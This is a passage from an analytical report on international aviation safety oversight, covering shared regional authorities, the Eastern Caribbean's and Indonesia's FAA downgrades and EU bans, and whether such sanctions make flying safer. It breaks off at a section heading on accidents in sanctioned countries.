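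This pattern is roughly what one would expect from help that consists mainly of courses, model documents and short visits. An adviser can leave a good inspection manual, but the authority still needs staff to use it and political backing to ground an airline. Low pay and political interference would produce the same pattern without any foreign help, so the figures do not show that donors chose the wrong projects. They suggest, however, that keeping inspectors in their jobs would achieve more than another model law.

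Africa has made clearer progress on urgent problems. The number of significant safety concerns on the continent fell from 15 in 2012 to 1 in 2021, according to AFCAC. It then rose and has been 3 since 2023. The remaining cases, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia and Zimbabwe, concern the design of flight procedures rather than the supervision of airlines.

### From advice to a shared authority

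Small countries that cannot each afford a full inspectorate can share one. In the example above, six countries with three airlines each would need 78 employees if they worked separately. One joint authority for all 18 airlines would need 28 (10 + 18). It would spend more on travel, and each country would still need a few officials of its own, but the saving would be large. International Airport Review cited such economies of scale as the case for regional bodies in its report on a 2017 forum in Ezulwini, Swaziland (now Eswatini).

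Regional safety oversight organisations vary in how much of their members' work they take over. The least ambitious give advice and write model rules. In closer arrangements, members can borrow each other's inspectors, but each national authority still signs its own certificates. In the most integrated, members delegate certification and inspection to a joint authority.

| Organisation | Members | Main role | Who certifies airlines? |
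|---|---|---|---|
| BAGASOO | A group of West African states | Advises governments and joins missions to weak authorities | National authorities |
| CASSOA | The eight states of the East African Community | Harmonises rules, organises training and helps with inspections | National authorities |
| Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority (ECCAA) | Six island states | Oversees aviation for all its members | The joint authority |

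BAGASOO has helped several governments write their national aviation policies, its head told Aviation & Allied Business Journal in the article *BAGASOO*. In 2025 it also helped ICAO and AFCAC advise Liberia, whose safety concern remained unresolved. This kind of cooperation requires little of governments, since each can ignore the advice.

CASSOA, based in Entebbe, Uganda, has common rules, but its members' results differ widely. Kenya and Rwanda are in Category 1 on the FAA's April 2025 list, while the EU bans all airlines certified in Tanzania and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Congo joined the East African Community only in 2022, but Tanzania was a founding member. Shared rules evidently do not ensure that every national authority enforces them. However, Kenya kept its rating despite Tanzania's failure, whereas it might have lost it under a joint authority.

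Central America's regional body, COCESNA, does more than supervise airlines. At a June 2026 meeting of aviation directors, it presented work on common regulations, accident investigation, and search and rescue, according to ICAO's *Summary of Discussions* (2026). Accident investigation is well suited to a regional body because a small country may go years without a major accident and cannot keep experienced investigators busy.

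Africa has many regional bodies, some with overlapping members, so governments may pay twice for similar work. In 2017, African ministers asked for a plan to strengthen these bodies. Experts approved a feasibility study at a workshop in Kampala in April 2025, and the resulting roadmap runs until 2035. Its goals include deciding how many bodies there should be and how large, and setting up common licensing systems for aviation staff by December 2030 (ICAO).

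Even the closest form of pooling leaves legal responsibility with each state, because the Chicago Convention places its duties on governments. A country that delegates inspections to a regional body must still pass the laws that give the body's inspectors their powers, pay its share and accept the body's decisions when they hurt a local airline. A member that fails to do this can damage the ratings of all the others.

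### The Eastern Caribbean's joint rating

The six island states that ECCAA oversees share one FAA rating, which makes them a good test of pooled oversight.

Their earlier joint body, the Directorate of Civil Aviation, lost Category 1 in June 1996. The states replaced it with ECCAA and each passed matching aviation laws, a step the prime minister of Saint Vincent named as one of the main difficulties. The regional airline LIAT was the first to go through certification again. The six states regained Category 1 in March 2006, almost ten years later, according to Searchlight's *Broader skies for Caribbean airlines* (2006).

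They lost it again on 8 May 2020, when the FAA (2020) announced the downgrade. The FAA had reviewed ECCAA in 2019 and made 14 recommendations. ECCAA quickly carried out 11 of them, many of which were administrative, as OECS's *Communiqué* (2020) explains. (The Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, or OECS, is the regional body to which all six belong.) The other three needed legislation in every member state:

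- adopting and publishing the safety oversight regulations
- putting Article 83 bis, on transferring duties for leased aircraft, into national law
- giving ECCAA's director general the power to issue and revise operating rules

ECCAA could not do any of this itself. Pooling makes inspectors cheaper, but it makes the result depend on the slowest of the six governments. If each government has a 90 per cent chance of passing a law by a deadline, and their delays are unrelated, the chance that all six succeed is only 53 per cent (0.9⁶).

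Saint Vincent's aviation minister blamed this weakness, saying that some members may have met the standards while others were well below them (Searchlight, 2022). His Antiguan counterpart similarly said in December 2025 that, however well Antigua does, it cannot return to Category 1 until all the islands reach the standard (Antigua News Room, *Fernandez Says Antigua Preparing for Critical Aviation Audit*, 2025).

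The governments had also neglected the joint authority. After the downgrade, they agreed to pay their arrears to ECCAA, keep later payments up to date and fill its board more quickly. To regain Category 1, they also had to give it more autonomy from direct political influence, according to Antigua.news' *Antigua and Barbuda, OECS aims to regain top airport rating* (2024). ECCAA depended on six governments instead of one, but it faced two of the same problems as a small national authority, unreliable funding and political control.

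ICAO set up an assistance strategy for ECCAA with support from Canada, Jamaica, Trinidad and Tobago, and the United States. The strategy combines technical missions with meetings to secure ministers' commitment. ECCAA's team also meets American officials every month, although a US government shutdown interrupted these meetings in late 2025.

By then ECCAA had finished the main regulations, its head said in Antigua News Room's *ECCAA Says Process Toward Category One Restoration Now Advancing*. It was waiting for a preliminary FAA visit, which would come before the formal assessment. In mid-November 2026 the six states were still in Category 2, more than six years after the downgrade. They have spent over half the time since June 1996 in that category.

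Mexico recovered in 28 months, perhaps because its airlines were losing far more money than those in the Eastern Caribbean. According to ch-aviation, the downgrade there affected only two routes, LIAT's flights from Antigua to San Juan and Saint Thomas. The tourists the islands depend on could still arrive on American airlines. Governments therefore had less reason to hurry, and few local airlines were large enough to pressure them.

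The region's record does not show that separate authorities would have done better. Each island would have had to pass the same laws and also find its own specialists. An alternative may be to rely on a large authority elsewhere, as Montserrat, another small OECS member, does. As a British territory, it uses the UK's aviation authority and shares the UK's Category 1 rating, so its rating does not depend on its neighbours' parliaments passing laws. A large authority can also spread its specialists over many airlines. An independent state could try to buy similar services from a strong authority, but it would still have to pass the laws and remain responsible for the result.

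### Do the gains last?

Donors know more about the help they delivered than about its lasting effects. ICAO's internal evaluators examined the AFI Plan in 2022 and found that many states still needed help and had recurring significant safety concerns. According to ICAO's summary of their findings (ICAO, 2025), the plan relied too much on audits and gave states too little support in correcting the faults those audits found. It had also set targets that neither the states nor ICAO had the capacity to meet, used its money inefficiently and done too little for regional bodies. Nobody had comprehensively analysed the underlying problems since 2008.

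The evaluators also asked ICAO to set out how it would phase out its help, and to monitor how much the plan contributed to states' progress. Without such monitoring, ICAO could not tell a lasting improvement from one that depended on visiting experts. ICAO says it has carried out most of the recommendations. But the new programme document, due in June 2024, was still awaiting approval in December 2025, and ICAO had not yet set up a formal way to raise funds.

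Africa's own targets have also proved hard to reach. Aviation ministers adopted the Abuja Safety Targets in 2012. More than a decade later, overall implementation stood at 46 per cent, Moores reports in *Experts See Progress Toward Meeting Africa’s Abuja Safety Targets*, though experts told her there had been more progress than the figure shows. The African Union endorsed revised targets in December 2024, with an action plan and an online tool for tracking results.

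A better test would follow each assisted authority for at least five years after a project ends. It would record the authority's scores for surveillance and the resolution of safety issues, and how many of the trained inspectors still work there. ICAO trained nine inspectors from eight states in 2025, so in most of those states a single resignation could undo the benefit.

The Eastern Caribbean kept Category 1 for 14 years, so its first recovery was more than a brief effort to pass an assessment. But keeping the rating still depended on governments continuing to pay for oversight and update their laws after the FAA left. Antigua and Barbuda pays its share of ECCAA's costs from a dedicated source, such as airport fees, and after the 2020 downgrade the heads of government considered doing the same. Such a fee can outlast a donor's project and is harder for a finance minister to cut, but it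 raises less money when fewer tourists come.

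## How did Indonesia recover from its bans?

Indonesia took more than nine years to regain its American Category 1 rating and almost eleven to get all its airlines off the EU's list. It rewrote its rules within about two years, but finding and training enough inspectors to enforce them took much longer. Fatal jet crashes became rarer over that time, though some of the improvement would probably have come without the bans.

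| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2007 | An Adam Air jet crashes into the sea off Sulawesi, killing all 102 people on board |
| 7 March 2007 | A Garuda Indonesia jet crashes at Yogyakarta, killing 21 |
| 16 April 2007 | The FAA announces Indonesia's move to Category 2 |
| 4 July 2007 | The EU bans all Indonesian airlines |
| 13 July 2009 | The EU readmits four airlines |
| 5 July 2010 | The EU readmits Indonesia AirAsia |
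| 16 June 2016 | The EU readmits Lion Air, Batik Air and Citilink |
| 15 August 2016 | The FAA restores Category 1 |
| 14 June 2018 | The EU lifts its remaining bans |

The date for Indonesia AirAsia comes from Aviation Safety Network, an accident database. The other EU dates are those of the regulations themselves.

### Fast growth and a frank audit

Indonesia opened its airline market to new companies around 2000. According to World Bank figures, its airlines carried about 10 million passengers in 2000 and 115 million in 2018. The Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), the part of the transport ministry that supervises airlines, did not keep up. *A Place on the List* (Pierobon, 2016) includes a 2005 Mandala Airlines crash among the accidents that led the EU to create its common list.

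After the two crashes of early 2007, the DGCA audited Indonesia's airlines, found that none met the safety standards, and published a rating of each. The ministry also drew up a plan for safer transport. The transport minister regarded the ratings as progress, but the FAA cited them, along with the accidents, changes in the DGCA's structure and public comments by officials, as reasons for downgrading the country. The minister and his director general told American diplomats that they found this hard to understand, according to *Indonesia* (2007), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in Jakarta.

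The FAA could hardly ignore an authority's admission that all its airlines fell short. But a government that sees another punished for such an admission may prefer to keep its audits secret.

### A downgrade that nobody noticed

The FAA decided urgently and without its usual assessment. A DGCA official asked why the agency was rating Indonesia at all, since no Indonesian airline had flights or code-shares to the United States. The FAA replied that Garuda had flown to Los Angeles in the 1990s, that Indonesia still had a Category 1 rating, and that Congress wanted American travellers to have safety information.

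American officials told the minister about the downgrade in early April, and the FAA changed the rating in a spreadsheet on its website on 5 April without announcing it. According to a second cable, U.S. Embassy Jakarta's *Announcement of FAA Category 2 Downgrade of Indonesia* (2007), DGCA officials had at first been open to a technical review by the FAA but now seemed to be backing away. One thanked the Americans for "keeping the downgrade out of the public eye" and hoped to win back the rating before anyone heard about it. The embassy complained that most senior officials did not see the matter as important and asked for a press release, which the FAA issued on 16 April.

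The cable is unusually direct evidence of how a rating works. Indonesian airlines lost no existing flights because of the downgrade, so its influence depended almost entirely on publicity. However, the embassy wanted the FAA to act, which may have influenced its account.

### Why the EU banned every airline

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 787/2007* (2007) gives several grounds for the ban:

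- The DGCA's own audit had found that no Indonesian airline met the standards.
- The FAA had downgraded the country.
- ICAO's audit and its follow-up had found serious shortcomings in Indonesia's oversight.
- The DGCA had not answered the Commission's questions adequately or on time.

These grounds overlap, because the FAA had relied partly on the DGCA's ratings. ICAO's audit was more independent. It had found 120 problems, according to AirlineRatings' *Indonesian airlines green light for US flights*.

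Indonesia had meanwhile begun to seek help. It held a safety conference in Bali with ICAO, IATA and the FAA on 3 July 2007, the day before the Commission adopted the ban. Oxford Business Group's *Grounded Carriers* reports that IATA also included Indonesia in a programme to raise airlines' operating standards.

European experts who visited that November found that the DGCA had begun to restructure itself and had given its inspectors more powers. But for the first ten months of the year it had been unable to carry out all its oversight duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 1400/2007* (2007). It planned to get more staff and money from the start of 2008.

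In April 2008 the EU kept the ban because neither Indonesia's authorities nor Garuda had shown that they had finished their corrections. Garuda said it was surprised by the decision and had already taken the necessary measures, according to The Jakarta Post's *Garuda 'surprised' EU ban extension* (2008).

### Four airlines return in 2009

A new aviation law took effect in January 2009, and the DGCA issued new safety regulations. On 10 June it certified Garuda, Mandala, Airfast and Premiair under these regulations. Garuda and Airfast had gone through a complete audit and recertification, while the DGCA checked Mandala and Premiair only against the new requirements.

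A European team arrived five days later. The DGCA could now show a system that recorded the deadline for correcting each fault, any extension and the date of correction. The team judged the DGCA's supervision of the four airlines adequate, and the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 619/2009* (2009) removed them from the list.

In February 2009 Indonesia notified ICAO that its rules differed from Annex 6, ICAO's standards for aircraft operations. Some of the differences could have reduced safety. Indonesia withdrew the notification in March and filed a shorter list of differences in May. The DGCA applied the new standards to the four airlines at once but gave the others until 30 November. Even Premiair had an exception, because one of its aircraft types still lacked the required collision-avoidance equipment.

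Starting with four airlines let the DGCA concentrate its scarce inspectors on those most likely to fly abroad. Passengers on the other Indonesian airlines benefited less. The Commission named 42 certified airlines in November 2007, not counting one duplicate, and 51 in July 2009. Adam Air was gone from the second list, which included eleven new names. If both lists were complete, the DGCA had more airlines to supervise two years into the ban than near its start.

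The government tried to reduce the number of small airlines. In 2009 it announced that each must operate at least ten aircraft, merge or close, according to Business Traveller's *Indonesian carriers to fly to Europe again* (2009). Having fewer airlines may make supervision easier, although a large fleet does not make an airline safe.

### The second round of reform

The EU cleared few airlines between 2010 and 2015. AIN's *EU Removes All Indonesian Carriers from Airline Blacklist* (2018) reports that only seven were removed before the ban ended, but the decisions of 2009, 2010 and 2016 alone removed eight. The Cabinet Secretariat of Indonesia's *EU Lifts Flight Ban on All Indonesian Airlines* (2018) also mentions removals in 2011.

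By November 2015, the ministry said it had completed 96.2 per cent of the corrections that followed an ICAO audit, and it estimated its audit score at more than 60 per cent, according to The Nation's *Indonesia to boost aviation standards* (2015). But an FAA assessment in early 2016 produced seven findings, and a European team noted that April that many new inspectors still needed training. The DGCA told the EU that it had since resolved the FAA's findings, but the FAA wanted monthly reports on inspector training, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/963* (2016).

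The FAA restored Category 1 that August. The Jakarta Post's *Indonesian airlines can fly to US as FAA upgrades safety rating* (2016) quotes the head of the DGCA thanking the FAA for its technical support. AirlineRatings quotes an official who said the effort had outlasted four ministers and four directors general. This turnover probably slowed the effort, since each new minister had to learn the problem and decide whether to fund a solution.

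The EU sent another team in March 2018. On a validation mission in October 2017, ICAO had given Indonesia an effective implementation score of 80.34 per cent, up from about 45 per cent in 2014. Such missions tend to raise scores, but 35 points in three years is still a large rise. The overall score does not show where the DGCA improved, but the European visits give a rough picture for four of ICAO's critical elements.

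| Critical element | Early in the ban | March 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating regulations | Some differences from ICAO's standards could reduce safety (2009) | A clear policy of following ICAO's latest amendments |
| Qualified personnel | Needed more staff and money (2007) | Enough staff, but inspectors needed more practical training |
| Surveillance | Not all duties carried out for ten months (2007) | Most inspections and audits carried out as planned |
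| Resolution of safety issues | New system for tracking corrections (2009) | 4 certificates revoked, 11 suspended and 21 warning letters since 2017 |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/871* (2018), which ended the ban, also says that the DGCA's budget was growing and that foreign experts worked there coaching inspectors. The penalties show that the DGCA was enforcing its rules, though not always against dangerous airlines. In an earlier case, it revoked one of Aviastar's certificates because the airline had too few aircraft.

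Indonesia also changed who its accident investigators report to. Their agency, known by its Indonesian initials KNKT, used to report to the transport minister, whose ministry it might have to criticise. Since 2012 it has reported to the president.

### Did the bans drive the reforms?

The bans clearly shaped the DGCA's work in 2009. It recertified the airlines that wanted to return to Europe before the others, invited European experts to check the result, and appeared before the EU's committee two weeks after the experts arrived.

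Public anger at home also mattered. It came before the American downgrade, as did the audit, the airline ratings and the safety plan. The minister told American diplomats that the past few months, which included two fatal crashes, had been "the most difficult in my life". Domestic and foreign pressure also reinforced each other, since the embassy found that officials took the downgrade less seriously while the Indonesian public did not know about it.

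Neither explanation easily accounts for the slow middle years. The American downgrade and most of the EU ban stayed in place throughout, so they cannot by themselves explain why reform sped up around 2015. The crash of an Indonesia AirAsia jet with 162 people on board in December 2014 renewed the domestic pressure. Airlines also had more to gain by then. Garuda wanted to fly to Los Angeles and New York, and the Lion Group, which owns Lion Air and Batik Air, was looking for growth outside Indonesia. A ban on foreign flights probably has little effect until airlines want to fly abroad.

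Most likely, crashes made ministers act, while the foreign assessments defined what they had to fix and kept the issue open after public attention faded. Foreign advisers then helped the DGCA do the work. We can't tell from the sequence of events how much each contributed.

### Did flying become safer?

Jet crashes that killed someone on board an Indonesian passenger airline's aircraft are rare enough to count individually.

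| Period | Years | Fatal jet crashes | Deaths on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2000 to the EU ban | 7.5 | 5 (Garuda 2002, Lion Air 2004, Mandala 2005, Adam Air and Garuda 2007) | about 250 |
| During the EU ban | 11 | 1 (Indonesia AirAsia 2014) | 162 |
| End of the ban to December 2025 | 7.5 | 2 (Lion Air 2018, Sriwijaya Air 2021) | 251 |

The fall after 2007 looks steep, especially since traffic was growing. If passenger numbers rose at a constant percentage rate from 10 million in 2000 to 115 million in 2018, Indonesian airlines carried about 130 million people from 2000 to 2007 and 700 million from 2008 to 2018.

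But the two crashes of 2007 helped cause the ban, so counting them makes the period before it look worse than it typically was. Without them, there were three fatal crashes before the ban and one during it. If the risk per passenger had stayed the same, each of the four crashes would have had a 16 per cent chance (130 ÷ 830) of falling in the first period. The chance that at most one would fall in the second period is:

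0.16⁴ + 4 × 0.16³ × 0.84 ≈ 1.4%

So the risk on jets very probably fell, but it also fell elsewhere. Barnett estimates that the death risk per boarding in the least developed countries as a group fell by two-thirds between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017. If Indonesia had only matched that drop, the share for the first period would be 36 per cent, and the same calculation gives about 13 per cent. Indonesia may have improved faster than other poor countries, but four crashes are too few to establish that.

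The jet record also leaves out much of the country's most dangerous flying. Turboprops serve short runways in mountainous regions such as Papua, where a Trigana Air aircraft crashed in August 2015, killing all 54 people on board.

The two crashes since 2018 also do not show that safety declined once the bans ended. Even if the yearly risk had not changed since 2007, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that at least two of the three later crashes happened after the bans ended. None of the six Asia-Pacific accidents that IATA recorded for 2025 involved an Indonesian airline.

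### What the investigations of Lion Air 610 and Sriwijaya Air 182 found

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Much of KNKT's 2019 report concerns Boeing's flight-control software, which repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data from one sensor. It also describes failures in Indonesia:

- *Maintenance:* Mechanics had installed a wrongly calibrated sensor the day before. KNKT could not establish that they had tested it properly.
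- *Reporting:* The crew of the previous flight met the same problem and landed safely, but did not fully record it. The mechanics and the next crew therefore lacked information that might have kept the aircraft on the ground.
- *Training:* Weaknesses that instructors had already noticed in the pilots' training reappeared during the emergency.

European experts had visited Lion Air in April 2016 and found that its systems for managing safety and quality worked well. Experts can confirm in a few days that an airline has a reporting system, but not that every tired crew will use it.

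The second crash is more troubling for the DGCA. On 9 January 2021, a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737-500 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta with 62 people on board. The automatic throttle had reduced power on one engine but not the other, and the aircraft rolled over before the pilots reacted correctly. KNKT found in its 2022 report that pilots had reported faults in this system dozens of times since 2013 and that mechanics had never identified the underlying mechanical problem. Indonesia also had no national standard for training pilots to recover from such a loss of control, which may have left the crew poorly prepared.

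The EU had seen signs of these weaknesses less than three years earlier. In March 2018 its team noted that Sriwijaya could not easily retrieve an aircraft's maintenance status and that its quality management was at an early stage. The team also said that DGCA inspectors needed more training in finding the root causes of faults and deciding when to close a case. At the hearing that May, Sriwijaya reported that all findings from the DGCA's 2017 inspections were closed, but this did not show that the underlying causes had been fixed.

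The crash might well have happened even if the Commission had kept Sriwijaya on the list. The flight was domestic, to Pontianak, and Sriwijaya had flown such routes throughout the ban.

### Why Indonesia is missing from the American list

The FAA's April 2025 list does not include Indonesia in either category. The list gives no reason, but the most likely one is inactivity, because the FAA removes countries whose airlines have had no flights or code-shares to the United States for two years. Garuda's plans for American routes in 2017 did not lead to any flights.

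A secret loss of confidence is less plausible, because the FAA would normally have announced a move to Category 2, as it did in 2007, if it had found Indonesia's oversight deficient again. Under today's inactivity rule, Indonesia might have avoided the 2007 downgrade, since Garuda's flights to Los Angeles had ended years earlier. Indonesia's absence therefore doesn't show whether its oversight has improved or declined since 2016.

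## Do ratings and bans make flying safer?

Ratings and bans could improve safety by keeping dangerous flights out of the United States or Europe, warning travellers, pushing weak authorities to reform, or reducing accidents in the sanctioned countries. EU bans keep flights out, and both tools have prompted some governments to reform. There is less evidence that travellers heed the warnings, and very little on whether accidents fall in sanctioned countries.

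Much of the evidence comes from the governments that impose the sanctions. The European Commission's *On the application of Regulation (EC) N° 2111/2005* (2010) called the EU list, then less than four years old, "a success story from every angle". The Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2019) is more thorough, drawing on a consultants' study with 44 interviews, 103 usable survey responses and three case studies.

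### Keeping dangerous flights out

A common EU ban stops airlines from flying to a nearby country instead, as they easily could under national bans before 2006. The 2019 evaluation describes a foreign airline that only some EU countries had banned. The airline moved its flights to the nearest airports that would still accept them, and the passengers finished the journey by bus.

It is harder to say how many dangerous flights to Europe the list prevented. Many listed airlines never flew there, and since 2014 EU rules have also required foreign airlines to get EASA's authorisation. By 2019 the Commission had banned every passenger airline that EASA had refused for safety reasons, so for those airlines the list added little protection beyond EASA's refusal.

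The evaluation's main figure is the SAFA ratio, which measures the problems that inspectors find in ramp inspections. The average fell from 1.67 in 2006 to 0.85 in 2009 and 0.65 in early 2018. Excluding the worst airlines would lower the average even if no airline improved, but it can hardly explain such a large fall. Suppose that the airlines the EU later banned accounted for 5 per cent of inspections in 2006, and that all the others already had the 2009 average. The banned airlines' ratio would then have been:

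(1.67 − 0.95 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 17

That is about 20 times the ratio of the other airlines, which is hard to believe. Some airlines probably improved, perhaps because they feared a ban, but the inspections changed too. The Commission's 2010 report mentions more uniform training for inspectors, and countries outside the EU later joined the programme. The fall therefore doesn't show how much the list contributed.

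The evaluators had also planned to look at accidents involving EU passengers from 2000 to 2016. The published evaluation gives no such trend.

### Do travellers heed the warnings?

The European Commission reported in June 2026 that, in the EU's regular Eurobarometer opinion poll, 50 per cent of Europeans said they knew of the EU list and 12 per cent said they checked it before flying. Only 8 per cent would book a flight with a listed airline.

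By these figures, the published list alone would put off at most roughly 11 per cent (0.12 × 0.92) of travellers about to book a banned airline, if the people who check it are like everyone else. Travellers who never open the list can still be warned, because the Commission notifies more than 40,000 travel agents of changes and booking systems must mark flights by banned airlines.

But survey answers are a poor guide to behaviour. Refusing a banned airline is easy in a survey, while a tourist in Nepal may have to choose between a listed airline and a long bus ride. The 8 per cent figure also applies only to travellers who know the airline is listed, and half of Europeans would not think to check.

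Passenger numbers are better evidence, though they also reflect cancelled routes and lost code-shares. Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, compared six countries that the FAA had downgraded with 12 others from 1994 to 2018. They estimated that a downgrade cut air passenger numbers by 22.7 per cent. The 95 per cent interval runs from a 42 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise, so the true effect could be zero.

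A difference-in-differences study should compare the change in the downgraded countries with the change in the others, but Sarmidi and colleagues' equation lacks the usual separate terms for country and period. The estimate may therefore partly reflect lasting differences between countries such as Ghana and Germany. A fall of almost a quarter also seems too large for a measure that mainly restricts flights to one country.

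The same paper summarises a 2015 study of the Philippines by Manuela and Vera, who found that the American downgrade had a minimal effect on the aviation sector, but that the EU ban that followed significantly reduced tourist arrivals and spending. A ban is more likely to have such an effect, since it is harsher and probably gets more attention in Europe, but evidence from one country can't settle the question.

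### Have nine in ten countries really met the standards?

The FAA argues that its ratings lead to reform. In a 2022 policy published in the Federal Register, it said that two-thirds of the authorities in its first assessments had deficiencies, while 90 per cent of rated countries were by then in Category 1. It called this "broad evidence of the program's effectiveness".

One of the two figures counts authorities in which inspectors found deficiencies, and the other counts final ratings, after countries have had a chance to correct the deficiencies.

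They also cover different countries. Many of the weakest authorities never enter the count, because none of their airlines applies to serve the United States. The FAA also removes inactive countries, and this alone can raise the share in Category 1. Suppose the FAA rates 100 countries and removes 17 of them for inactivity:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Share in Category 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 20 | 80% |
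| Removed | 5 | 12 | |
| After | 75 | 8 | 90% |

The share rises by ten points even though no country has hired an inspector or passed a law. Most of the removed countries in the example are in Category 2, which is realistic because the limits on new flights make them more likely to become inactive.

Countries have left Category 2 both by reforming and by being removed from the FAA's list. When the FAA downgraded India in January 2014, 16 of 88 rated countries were in Category 2, according to Centre for Aviation's *FAA downgrade shows systemic flaws in India’s aviation safety oversight*. By April 2025, only 4 of 84 were, which raised the share in Category 1 from 82 to 95 per cent. India and the Philippines were among the 16 and are now in Category 1. Ghana and Nicaragua were too, but they are no longer on the list, most likely because of inactivity. Removals can also hide reforms, as with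 Indonesia, which regained Category 1 before it disappeared from the list.

A fair test would follow every country the FAA has ever assessed, including those it later removed.

### How often do bans lead to reform?

In November 2009, the EU list had 15 countries under a general ban. Seven are no longer under one: Benin, Eswatini (then Swaziland), Gabon, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Zambia. The other eight, including Angola, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, are still under a general ban more than 16 years later.

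The 2019 evaluation is more favourable, partly because of whom the consultants asked. Officials of EU bodies and member states gave 71 of the 103 survey responses, and authorities outside the EU gave only 15. The consultants chose Kazakhstan, Mozambique and Zambia as the three case studies because they had been through the whole process, from investigation to removal from the list. Cases chosen this way can show how a ban leads to reform, but they can't show how often that happens.

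In Kazakhstan, people involved told the consultants that the ban had pushed the government into ambitious reforms and kept air safety on the political agenda for several years. But according to the evaluation, bans did not lead to such reforms in a number of countries.

The threat of a ban may achieve more than the ban itself. The Commission treats the limited fraction of its investigations that ended in a ban as a sign of deterrence, although some of the airlines it didn't ban may simply have been safe. The 2010 report has stronger evidence. It describes governments that suspended or restricted their own airlines after the Commission showed them proof of serious deficiencies. Because these governments acted before any ban, a count of listed countries would miss them.

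None of this shows what would have happened without the list. Some governments would have reformed anyway, and many received technical help at the same time.

### Thailand's two recoveries

Thailand resolved ICAO's safety concern in 28 months but needed more than nine years to regain its American rating.

After ICAO's poor audit in January 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped accepting new flights by Thai airlines. ICAO published its significant safety concern that June. In October the government replaced its Department of Civil Aviation with a new body, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand, which began to certify the country's airlines again from scratch. The FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December. The EU reviewed the case that month but did not ban any Thai airline. (Sarmidi and colleagues wrongly include Thailand among the countries it banned.)

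In August 2017 EASA began a two-year support project, under a contract with the new Thai authority, to help it resolve its problems and move towards EU-style rules. In September the authority stopped airlines that had not completed recertification from flying abroad, and in October ICAO lifted its concern. But the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

Money probably explains much of the difference. ICAO's concern threatened routes to Japan and South Korea, which mattered greatly to Thai airlines and the tourist industry. The American downgrade cost them little at first, because Thai Airways had ended its Los Angeles flights in October 2015 and no other Thai airline flew to the United States. But the two tests also differ, since ICAO's concern was about how Thailand had certified its airlines, whereas Category 1 depends on all eight critical elements. The pandemic also caused delays.

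### Why some countries recover faster

| Country | Sanction | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Category 2 | January 2014 to April 2015 | 14 months |
| Mexico | Category 2 | May 2021 to September 2023 | 28 months |
| Malaysia | Category 2 | November 2019 to October 2022 | almost 3 years |
| Thailand | Category 2 | December 2015 to April 2025 | over 9 years |
| Indonesia | Category 2 | April 2007 to August 2016 | over 9 years |
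| Eastern Caribbean | Category 2 | June 1996 to March 2006 | almost 10 years |
| Indonesia | EU ban | July 2007 to June 2018 | almost 11 years |
| Kyrgyzstan | EU ban | October 2006 to June 2026 | over 19 years |
| Libya | EU ban | since December 2014 | almost 12 years so far |
| Nepal | EU ban | since 2013 | about 13 years so far |

The three quickest recoveries were in countries whose airlines already flew to the United States and wanted to expand there. In the slower American cases, airlines had few or no flights to the United States. This fits the idea that a sanction works through the airlines that lose money because of it.

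But countries whose airlines fly long international routes also tend to have larger authorities, and may need fewer corrections to begin with. Ten cases are too few to separate the two explanations. Political attention also matters, since Kyrgyzstan's reforms began only after 16 years, when the president backed them.

The length of a recovery also depends on when one starts counting. The law firm Pillsbury traces India's downgrade to FAA concerns in 2009, so India's quick recovery followed about five years of warnings. A fast recovery may not last, and the FAA has reviewed both Mexico and India again this year.

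### Suriname passed one test and failed the other

Two agencies that judge countries by the same ICAO standards should usually agree. The table compares the FAA's April 2025 list with the EU's June 2026 list.

| FAA rating | EU bans all airlines | EU bans some airlines | EU bans none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 (80 entries) | 1 (Suriname) | 0 | 79 |
| Category 2 (4 entries) | 0 | 2 (Russia, Venezuela) | 2 (Bangladesh, Eastern Caribbean) |

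The two lists agree on most countries, but mainly because most rated countries have no serious problem. Of the 16 countries under a general EU ban, 15 have no American rating, so one list can rarely be used to check the other. The exception is Suriname, on which the two lists contradict each other.

The FAA's list of 18 April 2025 puts Suriname in Category 1, meaning that it meets ICAO standards. Less than seven weeks later, on 3 June, the EU banned all its airlines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1144* (2025) describes what a European team had found there in February:

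- Suriname had not amended its aviation law since 2002. Inspectors still had no legal power to enter airlines' premises or see their documents, a gap that ICAO had pointed out in 2009.
- The authority had too few staff and no budget for regular training.
- It closed some cases without finding the cause of the problem, and left others open for too long without penalising the airline.
- The team visited three airlines and found the same serious faults in the flight operations of all three. The authority knew of these faults but had not restricted any flights.

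Under the FAA's rules, failing one critical element is enough for Category 2, and Suriname appears to have failed several. An old assessment may partly explain the FAA's rating, but the gap in the law had existed since 2002, and the FAA is supposed to consider ICAO's findings in its risk analysis every year. The FAA doesn't publish the date of its last assessment or its reasons, so outsiders can't tell whether it missed the problem or judged it differently.

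Europe's own tools also conflicted for a time. Surinam Airways held an EASA authorisation and was flying to EU territory when the Commission banned it along with the rest. EASA audited the airline during the European visit and found faults that the Surinamese authority should have noticed.

The disagreements over Bangladesh and the Eastern Caribbean are less worrying than the one over Suriname. The EU does not have to ban a country's airlines whenever its aviation authority falls short on one element, so a country can deserve Category 2 without deserving a ban. Suriname is the reverse case, because it passed the FAA's test, which should be the stricter one. One contradiction doesn't make the ratings useless, but a Category 1 rating is weaker assurance than the FAA's definition suggests.

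Suriname also shows that banning one airline may do little to change the authority that oversees it. The EU banned Suriname's Blue Wing Airlines in July 2010. Almost 15 years later, the law had not changed and many of the faults remained.

### Do accidents fall in sanctioned countries?

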